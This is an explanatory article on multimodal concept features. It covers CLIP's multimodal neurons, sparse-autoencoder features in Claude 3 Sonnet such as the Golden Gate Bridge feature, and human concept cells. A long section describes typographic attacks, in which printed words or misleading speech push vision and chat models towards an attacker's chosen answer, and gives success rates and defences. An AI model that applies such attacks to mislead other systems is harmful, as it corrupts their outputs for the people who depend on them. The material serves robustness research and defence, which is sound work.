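# Multimodal concept features: units in neural networks that respond alike to text and images

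## What it means for a unit to respond alike to words and pictures

A multimodal feature is a unit inside a neural network that responds to the same concept in both text and images. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024, contains a well-known example that fires on the name of the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found this feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, using a tool they had trained only on text.

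Researchers have since found such units for people, animals, places and more abstract ideas, in models of quite different designs, but they disagree about how to explain them. Some think a model forms a single unit for each concept, and both words and pictures feed into it. Others think the concepts come from text and the model translates pictures into them. A third group thinks the network mostly represents words and pictures along separate directions, so shared units are the exception. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "respond alike" means.

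### Neurons, features and dictionaries

A neural network turns each input into activation vectors, which are lists of numbers that each layer computes from the layer before. A language model has one vector per layer for every position in its input, where a position holds a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image. A neuron is a single built-in unit of the network, with one activation value per position. A feature is a direction in the space of activation vectors that represents something recognisable, such as a person, a bridge or a bug in a program.

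Neurons are often a poor place to look for concepts in large language models, although they are the obvious place to start because they are already part of the network. A space with thousands of dimensions can contain far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and according to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of Claude's features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

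To find features that no single neuron carries, they used a sparse autoencoder, also called a dictionary. This is a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activation vectors from a few active parts out of very many. The parts are numbered slots called latents (many papers simply call them "features"). Latent $i$ fires on an activation vector $x$ with strength

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

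where $w_i$ is a learned vector, $b_i$ is a learned number, and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. The product $w_i \cdot x$ grows as $x$ extends further along $w_i$, and a negative $b_i$ works as a threshold. The dictionary then rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$, plus a constant vector:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on activity, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$. The penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given input.

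The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Each dictionary can therefore leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and a concept without its own latent may still have a direction in the model.

Each latent has two vectors, which can point in different directions. The vector $w_i$ determines when the latent fires, and $d_i$ is what it contributes to the reconstructed activation. Because the encoder formula accepts any vector of the right length, researchers can train a dictionary on text and then run it on the activations at image positions. This is how such a dictionary could reveal latents that respond to pictures.

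### Three kinds of input that go by the name of text

Papers in this field use "text" for three different inputs, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

When somebody types into a chat window, software cuts the characters into pieces, called text tokens, and passes the model a number for each one. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that a sequence of integers is a language model's only "sensory" input.

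Rendered text is text that appears as pixels in an image, such as the words on a street sign in a photograph or in a screenshot of an email. A vision model has to recognise the shapes of the letters before it can interpret the words.

A text-coded drawing is a picture written in characters or code and given to the model as text tokens. Examples include ASCII art, which can build a face out of punctuation marks, and SVG, a code format that lists shapes and their coordinates. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied both in *Circuits Updates*. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, they describe a feature that fires over the eyes of an ASCII face and also on eyes in SVG code and in prose in several languages. The model receives no pixels, so this is evidence of abstraction across written forms and only indirect evidence about images.

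### Three ways to build a model that handles both

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two separate networks. A vision encoder turns an image into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Contrastive training computes the cosine similarity of all $n^2$ pairings in a batch of $n$ images and their $n$ captions (the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones). It then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the $n$ true pairs and lower that of the $n^2 - n$ mismatched pairs. This objective compares only the final vectors, so it doesn't require the two networks to work alike internally. The vision encoder's neurons never receive text tokens. OpenAI describes a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP that responds to a spider, the comic-book character and the word "spider", but the neuron receives that word as text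 rendered in an image.

Many vision-language models instead start from two finished networks, a language model trained on text and a vision encoder trained separately. A small trained layer, the adapter, feeds the encoder's output into the language model. In the simplest version, which *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes with LLaVA as an example, the encoder and the language model stay frozen, and the image vectors pass through a thin adapter to become a prefix to the text. The adapter is trained only on how well the language model predicts text. The language model therefore learned all its concepts before it received any images. If one of its features fires on a picture, the adapter must have mapped the image to a vector that the feature already responded to. In practice, as *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) notes, builders often fine-tune the joined system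 afterwards. This inference is then less certain, because fine-tuning may have changed the feature itself.

The third design trains one network on both modalities together. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a version that turns images into a series of patch vectors, interleaves these with text tokens, and trains a single network from scratch to predict the next token. Training scores the predictions only at text tokens, so even here language supplies all the targets. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini among the models that have had vision from the start, and says the whole field is moving in that direction. Model size may be one reason for the shift. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) compared mixing in images from the beginning with adding them after a text-only phase. Adding them late reduced text performance by about the same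 amount at every model size. It improved vision performance, but the gain was inversely proportional to the square root of model size, so a model four times as large gained half as much.

The designs differ in which kinds of text can reach the units that researchers examine:

| Network | Text tokens | Rendered text | Text-coded drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's vision encoder | no | yes | no |
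| CLIP's text encoder | yes | no | yes, as characters |
| Language model without vision | yes | no | yes |
| Language model with an adapter | yes | yes, through the vision encoder | yes |
| Model trained on both together | yes | yes | yes |

### Four tests of "alike"

The least demanding test is whether the unit fires on both a picture of a thing and the thing's name. This is easy to check, but a unit that fires on everything passes, and among millions of latents some will fire on any given picture and word by chance.

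So the unit should also rarely fire on anything other than its concept. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity, and measured it by having a second model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations of a feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored well, but weak ones were less specific, and the bridge feature seems to fire faintly on other San Francisco landmarks. All the graded examples came from the text they had used to train the dictionary, so the scores don't measure how specific the same features are on images. Testing whether a unit fires on *every* instance of its concept is even harder, because nobody has an unbiased way to generate all the instances.

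A stricter requirement is that the concept has the same direction in both modalities. A small worked example shows how far this can come apart from the first two tests. Let activation vectors have just two coordinates, and take a latent with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -1$. A photograph of the bridge lands at $(4, 3)$ and the bridge's name at $(4, -3)$. Both give an activation of $4 - 1 = 3$. An unrelated photograph at $(0.5, 3)$ gives $\text{ReLU}(-0.5) = 0$. Judged by its firing, the latent is a perfect multimodal feature. But the cosine between photograph and name is only

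$$\frac{4 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot (-3)}{5 \cdot 5} = \frac{7}{25} = 0.28$$

while the cosine between the two photographs is about 0.72. The picture of the bridge lies closer to a picture of something else than to its own name. The latent takes no account of this, because it depends on the first coordinate alone and the inputs differ in the second. One unit can respond alike to inputs that lie far apart.

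The three activations do not show whether the bridge has one direction or two in this toy network. Suppose that photographs in general cluster around $(0.5, 3)$ and texts around $(0.5, -3)$. The second coordinate then only marks the kind of input, a separation that researchers call the modality gap. Measured from the centre of its own cluster, the bridge is a shift of $(3.5, 0)$ in both cases, and the cosine between the two shifts is 1. Suppose instead that photographs and texts both centre on $(0.5, 0)$. The shifts become $(3.5, 3)$ and $(3.5, -3)$, with a cosine of 0.15, so the bridge has two directions and a single latent responds to both. The latent's activations are 3, 3 and 0 under either assumption. Determining whether a concept shares a direction across modalities therefore requires comparing the vectors themselves and stating what was subtracted first.

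The strongest test is to change the unit, either by setting its activation by hand (steering) or by switching it off (ablation), and see whether behaviour changes for both kinds of input. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes, but not that it affects how the model handles pictures. To show both, switching the feature off would have to make the model worse at recognising the bridge in a photograph and at answering written questions about it. It might not, since *Same Task, Different Circuits (2025)* found that vision-language models handled matching visual and textual tasks with different sets of components.

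The tests are ordered by how much passing each one would establish, but a unit can pass a later test without passing an earlier one. For example, the straddling latent in the second toy network fails the direction test, but the rest of the network might still rely on it for both photographs and names.

### Concept cells in human patients

The idea of a multimodal unit comes from neuroscience, and OpenAI compared the Spider-Man neuron to a "Halle Berry" neuron in the human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons in eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. Within hours, the team showed the patient three to eight different views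 of each subject that had triggered a response.

A unit here is one cell, or a few that the electrode could not separate. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. One fired in response to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters of her name, but not to other images of Catwoman. Another responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and pictures of the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response matched what the patient believed the building was. Eight of the 132 units responded selectively to an individual and to the matching name. The names appeared as letters on a laptop screen, so they were rendered text, as in CLIP.

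The group then added sound. According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, they recorded over 750 neurons in seven patients and presented each person or object as three pictures, a printed name and a name read aloud. Some cells responded to the same individual in all these forms. *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009) reports that such responses can arise within a day or two.

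These units probably each respond to more than one person or thing, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues declined to call them "grandmother cells", a term for hypothetical neurons that each stand for only one. Some of the units responded to more than one individual, and a half-hour session covers only a tiny part of what a person knows. They also reasoned that if one can find a picture that activates a given cell in so short a time, the cell probably responds to many things. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, cite estimates consistent with this reasoning. Of roughly a billion neurons in that part of the brain, fewer than a million are estimated to help represent any one concept, and each neuron is estimated to help represent between 50 and 150 concepts. They treat these numbers as upper bounds because the pictures mattered to the patients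 and because the most selective cells are the easiest to miss.

*An extension of the localist representation theory* argues from the same recordings that grandmother cells do exist. But one of its examples fits the strict definition poorly, because a neuron that fired in response to Oprah Winfrey's pictures and her written and spoken name also fired, more weakly, in response to Whoopi Goldberg.

The newest recordings give a better idea of how common such cells are. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, followed 1,415 units in 17 patients through an evening and a night. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 (27%) also responded to its written name. The share was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex. The patients learned a story built from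 the pictures, and during deep sleep the cells for its characters and objects became active together again, though not in the order of the story.

Researchers still dispute what the cells respond to. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, from February 2026, presents evidence that neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to whatever falls within a certain region of a space of visual features. If so, a cell that seems to stand for a person might instead stand for a certain look. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) object to a study that proposed such "feature neurons" because it showed each picture only once, set a low bar for what counted as a response, and recorded responses too late to belong to visual perception. Written names are a more direct check, because the letters of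 a name look nothing like a face. The 86 cells that Niediek and colleagues identified responded to both a picture and its name. The other 228 responded only to the picture, so a purely visual explanation remains possible for them.

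## The case for one unit per concept: neurons in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described the first artificial counterparts to human concept cells, neurons in CLIP that respond to the same person, place or idea in photographs, drawings and writing. They studied only CLIP's vision encoder, so "text" in their work always means text rendered in an image. They were less interested in agreement between the vision encoder and the text encoder, because contrastive training is designed to produce it. Training does not require the vision encoder to use a single neuron for both a spider and the written word "spider", but it learned one anyway.

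The encoders they examined are ResNets, image networks made mostly of layers that apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. The team found multimodal neurons in every size of CLIP they looked at, and did most of the detailed work on a mid-sized model called RN50x4. They also looked at an earlier version of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to predict captions instead of matching them to images, and its features looked much the same. So contrastive training doesn't seem to be necessary for multimodal neurons, although both versions learned from captions.

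### Finding out what a neuron responds to

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the network and see which activate a neuron most. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered the Spider-Man neuron this way. To test responses to text, the team rendered English words as images and recorded which words activated each neuron most.

Feature visualisation starts from an image and keeps adjusting the pixels to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. This often fails for neurons with several facets, which are distinct categories of image that all activate the same neuron, such as faces, logos and lettering. The resulting image tends to show only one facet or blend several into something unrecognisable.

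Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the image towards a chosen theme. For the theme of faces, they collect pictures of faces and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to distinguish them from ordinary pictures. The probe uses the activations of an early layer. Let $g(x)$ be those activations for an image $x$, let $f$ be the rest of the computation up to the neuron, and let $w$ be the probe's weights. They then search for the image that maximises

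$$f(g(x)) + w^T\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first term is the neuron's activation. In the second, $g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))$ estimates how much each early activation contributes to the neuron, and the probe's weights reward contributions that are typical of faces. A simpler objective, which adds the probe's output $w^T g(x)$ directly, gave much worse pictures. The authors believe the gradient helps by filtering out early activations that have no bearing on the neuron. A face produced in this way shows that a face *can* activate the neuron, but not how often real photographs of faces do.

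All of these methods focus on a neuron's strongest responses. To cover the whole range, the team divided the neuron's pre-ReLU activations into equal intervals, from the most negative to the highest. They sampled a fixed number of images from each interval, and a person sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. The resulting plots show the share of images in each category at each activation level. They are a good test of whether a strong activation reliably indicates the concept. They are a poor test of whether the neuron misses instances of it, because most images produce activations near zero, and a few missed instances of a rare category would be hard to find among them.

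The authors also checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense on its own. The authors could not explain the remaining 6%. These figures don't measure how many neurons are multimodal, because a neuron that responds only to watermarks would also count as interpretable.

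### People, regions and emotions

The Spider-Man neuron responds to spiders, the costumed hero and the written word "spider". It also responds to Peter Parker, the hero's civilian identity, and to other heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. A shared shape is unlikely to explain these responses, as with the human cells that respond to written names. By comparison, a neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to people's faces in photographs but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

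Donald Trump is the one person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model, and they tested it more thoroughly than the Spider-Man neuron. They labelled about 650 images across the range of activations. Of the images that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump, including pictures of him, his slogans and political symbols. People who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated the neuron more weakly.

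Some images, including rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr., pushed the activation well below zero. Only four of the labelled images fell into this category, so the team added the top ten results from searches for "black rights" and "gay rights" each. These gave activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. The label "Trump detector" therefore fits only the top of the neuron's range. Lower down, the neuron measures something more like how closely a picture is associated with Trump.

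A region neuron responds to the names of cities and countries in one part of the world, and to that region's architecture, wildlife, well-known people and the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also fire for the right area of a world map, even when the map has no labels. To estimate how common region neurons are, Goh and colleagues looked at the five words that activated each neuron most. In RN50x4, all five were explicitly geographic for 64 neurons, or 2.5%. Including neurons whose top words are only indirectly geographic, such as "hockey" for Canada, they estimate that about 4% of neurons are regional, or up to 8% under a looser definition.

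RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. The researchers labelled more than 400 images for the one that covers East Africa. Its strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, mostly tracked the ethnicity of the people pictured, a pattern the researchers would have missed if they had looked only at the top images. They suggest that ethnicity gives weak evidence about a region in almost every picture of people, while a flag gives strong evidence but rarely appears.

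Emotion neurons are similarly broad. The surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and to shocked faces, even when something covers most of the face. Another, labeled the mental illness neuron, responds most strongly to words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "therapy", and more weakly to sad or stressed faces. Images of sport and music events are among those that push its activation furthest below zero.

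CLIP has dozens of emotion neurons, but English has far more words for emotions. To see how the encoder covers the rest, the authors approximated the score that CLIP gives to an image and a caption as

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^T \, W \, x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\| \, \|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

Here $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the vision neurons in the second-to-last layer, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the caption's vector, and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For each caption, $W x_{\text{text}}$ gives every vision neuron a weight. For the caption "I feel bored", most of the weight is on a neuron for relaxation and a neuron for grumpiness. Jealousy combines success with grumpiness, and surprise combines celebration with shock. The authors removed some neurons from these lists by hand, so the combinations look tidier than the raw weights. The combinations still suggest that many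 concepts have no neuron of their own and that CLIP represents them with a few neurons for other concepts.

### Inverse grounding

Goh and colleagues explain why a vision network would develop such neurons by pointing to CLIP's text encoder. Language models learn topic features, which group words by subject, and so do word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a vector based on the words that appear near it. For captions to match their images, either the text encoder has to lose its topic features or the vision encoder has to develop visual equivalents. The neurons suggest that the vision encoder developed them.

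Training on captions also rewards this kind of knowledge directly. The caption for a photograph taken in a stadium will probably name the sport and perhaps a player. An encoder that recognised only grass, shirts and a ball would often match such photographs to the wrong captions.

Researchers often hope to "ground" language models by training them on images as well, to tie their grasp of language more closely to the world. The authors call what happened in CLIP "inverse grounding", because vision becomes more abstract through its connection to language.

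If this account is right, the vision encoder should arrange written words roughly as a word embedding does. The authors tested this by rendering words as images, passing them through the encoder and subtracting the average output for 10,000 English words. The nearest neighbours of "Jesus" were "Christ", "God" and "Bible". The neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", which are related in meaning, but also "Francis", which is only spelled similarly. The well-known word-embedding sum in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen" also worked in some cases, once the authors masked neurons that respond to strings of letters such as "-ing".

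Without the subtraction, the cosine similarity between the images of "Terrorism" and "Muslim" was about 0.98, but any two words scored high because all the images showed black letters on a white background. After the subtraction, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still had a cosine similarity of 0.52, the highest observed between "Terrorist" and any word that doesn't contain "terror". Word embeddings have similar biases, so the vision encoder seems to have learned prejudices along with topics. OpenAI reports other cases, including an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

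Inverse grounding explains why the vision encoder represents topics, but not why a topic should end up in a single neuron. CLIP's last step is close to a weighted sum, which could recover a topic just as well from a pattern spread over many neurons. The authors found individual neurons easier to interpret than random directions, but this was an impression they didn't measure. Better evidence comes from a classifier they restricted to an average of three neurons for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its top five guesses included the right class 56.4% of the time. That is poor for an image classifier, but it shows that a few neurons can carry a lot of information about an object.

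The authors don't claim that there is one unit per concept. They don't call the neurons grandmother neurons, because the neurons also respond to associated things, and they worry that even the term "concept neurons" would encourage people to read too much into them. They prefer to see each one as a visual topic feature, which fires for things that a word embedding would place close together. On this view, a person neuron responds to many things associated with the person, and most strongly to the person.

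### Typographic attacks

A neuron that responds to both a thing and its name makes CLIP vulnerable to misleading text in images. OpenAI gives the example of a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and also to a row of dollar signs. When CLIP classifies a photograph, the score for each class is approximately a weighted sum of neuron activations. The finance neuron raises the score for "piggy bank" whether it is responding to a piggy bank or to dollar signs. Dollar signs printed over a photograph of a dog can therefore raise that score above the score for every breed of dog.

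Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, suggested testing such typographic attacks after the team found that the model was using written words to classify images. The first attacks needed only pen and paper. The Decoder describes the best-known one, in which CLIP classifies an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note.

Goh and colleagues then ran an automated test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They printed the attack text at the same eight places on each photograph and counted a success whenever the target class became CLIP's top answer. Photographs that CLIP had already assigned to the target class did not count. The table gives the results for four of the attacks.

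| Text printed on the photograph | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

CLIP had classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly before the attacks. Ordinary mistakes can't account for the success rates, because a mistake would count as a success only if it landed on one particular class out of a thousand. For one photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP's top answer was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. Printing "pizza" over the photograph reduced that probability to 1.5% and raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7%.

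The team found "pizza" and "shark" by trying out short names of ImageNet classes. These attacks might work only because the printed word matches all or part of the class name. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by searching for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. The class name "waste container" doesn't include "trash", but a neuron that responds to waste containers also responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage". The 95.4% success rate for "trash" is therefore stronger evidence that the network links words and pictures internally. It doesn't establish that this one neuron is responsible, since printing a word on a photograph changes many other activations too.

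"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compares typographic attacks on CLIP to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP had a very high error rate on the same task, and unlike a person, it can't take longer on harder cases.

### How newer models and defences fare

The original model, RN50x4, does very badly on a more recent test. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,162 photographs of everyday objects next to sticky notes with a misleading handwritten word. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note, so guessing would give 50%. RN50x4 scored 98.19% with the writing covered and 32.90% with it visible, so it chose the written word about two times out of three. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average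 of 26 percentage points. Model size made no noticeable difference, but one architecture scored anywhere from 68% to 92% on the pictures with visible writing, depending on its training data.

Chat models that accept images varied widely. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) lost about 3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) lost about 8. All the LLaVA versions in the test used the same CLIP encoder, which scored only 34% by itself. It scored 58% when joined to a language model with 7 billion parameters and 85% with one of 34 billion. The encoder's output must therefore still contain enough information to identify the object, and a better language model makes more use of it.

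Two simple remedies failed in the same study. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt made little difference. Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a LLaVA model with an encoder that is much more robust on its own, but accuracy on the attacked pictures fell from 55% to 45%. The new model was also worse on the pictures without visible writing, and the team hadn't tuned its training, so this is weak evidence against better encoders.

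More successful defences interfere with how the encoder handles written words. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP models with vision transformers, which split an image into patches and gather a summary of it in an extra position called the class token. Attention heads move information between these positions. Using linear probes, the team found that information about the object builds up gradually in the class token from layer to layer, while information about a printed word stays low at first and then rises sharply in the second half of the network.

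They then ranked the heads by how much of the class token's attention went to patches with text, and switched heads off in that order. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on attacked images, and stopped when accuracy on normal images had dropped by a percentage point. The final sets contained at most 10.1% of the heads. Switching them off raised accuracy by up to 22 points on attacked ImageNet pictures and lowered it by less than one point on normal ones. In a medical model that classifies skin lesions, printed words had lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and the method recovered up to 19.

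These results refine the idea that a single unit responds to both words and things. Written words reach CLIP's summary largely through their own small set of heads, and the network can still recognise objects without those heads. Single neurons could still respond to both if the two kinds of information stay separate until late in the network, where Goh and colleagues found their neurons. But they studied ResNets, so the comparison with transformers is indirect.

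Liu, Ye and colleagues found the same division with a different method in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026). They trained a sparse dictionary with separate latents for each attention head, and measured how similar the images that activate each latent are. Latents for objects fire on images that resemble each other, while latents for text fire on images that have little in common except writing. Many heads have overwhelmingly one type of latent. The team suppressed the heads whose latents fired on unusually dissimilar images, either for every input or only when a head was more active than usual.

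The table compares their results with those of two earlier defences, averaged over five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix, the oldest, learns a special token that goes in front of the class names. The last three columns give results on sets of photographs with misleading words.

| Defence | Normal ImageNet photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
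| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Low-similarity heads, always suppressed | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Low-similarity heads, suppressed only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

These gains have not carried over well to chat models. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, the same group, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), switched off text-reading heads in the vision encoders of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. Accuracy on questions about attacked pictures rose by less than 2 points for every model, and by only 0.01 for one. Hufe and colleagues had warned that this might happen because such models also use the vectors for individual patches, which lets words bypass the class token. But Liu, Ye and colleagues silenced the chosen heads for all patches,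 and accuracy still improved little.

Editing the picture works better for these models. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) first compared ways of altering the misleading words. Two open models averaged 57% accuracy on attacked pictures and 89% on clean ones. Blurring, rotating or otherwise changing only the look of the words raised accuracy on attacked pictures to 65%, while changing or removing their meaning raised it to 87%. Some of the latter changes deleted the text altogether, so the comparison doesn't isolate meaning perfectly, but the models evidently respond much more to what the words mean than to how they look.

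Their defence looks for text that might affect the answer and makes two edited copies of the picture, each with different words that are irrelevant to the question and the scene. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the defence uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original picture. Across four models, including GPT-4.1-mini, this corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors the attacks caused and made 0.5% to 1.1% of the right answers wrong. The defence doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it also works on closed models.

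Another option is a vision encoder that accepts written instructions. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes one that becomes more robust when instructed to ignore text in the image. Speech creates a similar weakness. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026), adding misleading speech to otherwise unchanged videos made Qwen3-Omni-30B give the attacker's answer 61% of the time, up from 14%.

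### Concepts without a neuron and neurons without a single concept

Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. Goh and colleagues found that the model represents them with combinations of neurons, often ones for related people or subjects. The Trump neuron, for instance, helps to represent Mike Pence. Neurons with a clear main subject also respond to people and things associated with it. A Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and a neuron for morning fires for pictures of breakfast.

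Which concepts get a neuron also varies from model to model. Every model the team examined has a neuron for Australia, but some lack one for the United Kingdom and seem to include it in a neuron for Europe. How often a subject appears in the training data doesn't fully explain the difference. The team suspects that models vary more when a broader category can absorb the smaller one. Australia is both a country and a continent, so it has no obvious broader category. If a concept can have its own neuron in one model and share one in another, counting neurons is a poor way to determine which concepts a model can represent.

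Other neurons, which the authors call "conjoined", join concepts that don't belong together. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The link seems to start with spelling and then spread to other kinds of input. A neuron for angels also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. The authors don't rule out coincidence, since each concept has many facets that might happen to overlap. But if the pattern is real, a neuron that responds to a word and a picture may have come to respond to one of them because of similar spelling, so responses to both don't show that it represents their shared meaning.

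The neurons' response to the meaning of written words also varies by language. Although OpenAI filtered CLIP's training data for English, a neuron for positive feelings responds to "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". OpenAI's researchers found no case in which a neuron responded to the meaning of a word in a non-Latin script. Arabic or Chinese writing activates the neuron for the corresponding region, whatever the words mean.

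San Francisco is perhaps the clearest case of a concept that CLIP has learned without a dedicated neuron. When OpenAI's researchers ran their own photographs of the city through the model, it could often identify the city, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. But they report that they found no San Francisco neuron, and that the concept didn't break down neatly into others such as "California" and "city". They believe the information is somewhere in the activations, either as a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron or in some more complicated form.

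## The case from language models: dictionary features in Claude

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions like the one CLIP may use for San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, each of which produced a dictionary of features. Even the smallest dictionary had a San Francisco feature, and the largest had eleven narrower ones instead. Some features also responded to images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

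### From neurons to dictionaries

Examining single neurons worked fairly well for CLIP's vision encoder but much less well for Claude. Templeton and colleagues found no neuron with a correlation above 0.3 for 82% of the features they sampled. A neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in a feature's activation ($0.3^2 = 0.09$). The researchers also inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of features and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

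The neurons could still have had clear meanings of their own, so the team compared 50 random neurons with 50 random features by hand. The neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. In a larger comparison of 100 neurons and 100 features, Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features.

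The team applied the dictionaries to the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They chose a point halfway through the model because they expected to find its more abstract features there. They also worried that Claude might build up a single feature over several layers, and the residual stream already combines those layers' contributions.

The dictionaries were trained on text that resembled part of Claude's pretraining data, with no images and no conversations in Claude's chatbot format. Activations at image positions were therefore very different from anything the dictionaries had learned to reconstruct. Yet several latents fired on pictures of the same things they responded to in text. If Claude had represented pictures along an entirely separate set of directions, the latents should have either not fired on them or fired without any pattern.

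The dictionary was trained only on text, but Claude 3 Sonnet itself accepts images, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on text alone learns what a bridge looks like. It also doesn't show how images came to activate those features, and Templeton and colleagues don't describe how Claude's vision was built. If it uses an adapter, the adapter may have been trained to map images to concepts Claude had already learned from text. If Claude was trained on text and images together, the features may have responded to both from the start.

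### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

On text, the feature's strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge. To see whether the feature depends on English, the team tested it on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in other languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They removed any English in brackets, which could have activated the feature by itself. In every example, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features in the dictionary. By contrast, OpenAI's researchers found no neuron in CLIP that responded to the meaning of a word in a non-Latin script.

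For pictures, the team also had to filter out features that fired strongly on many pictures regardless of what they showed. They did this by discarding every feature that was active on a control picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first for a picture of the bridge. The table compares the top features for that picture with the top features for the word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge".

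| Rank | The written word | The picture, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Golden Gate Bridge | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 | The word "bridge" in several languages | Places and phone numbers in San Francisco |
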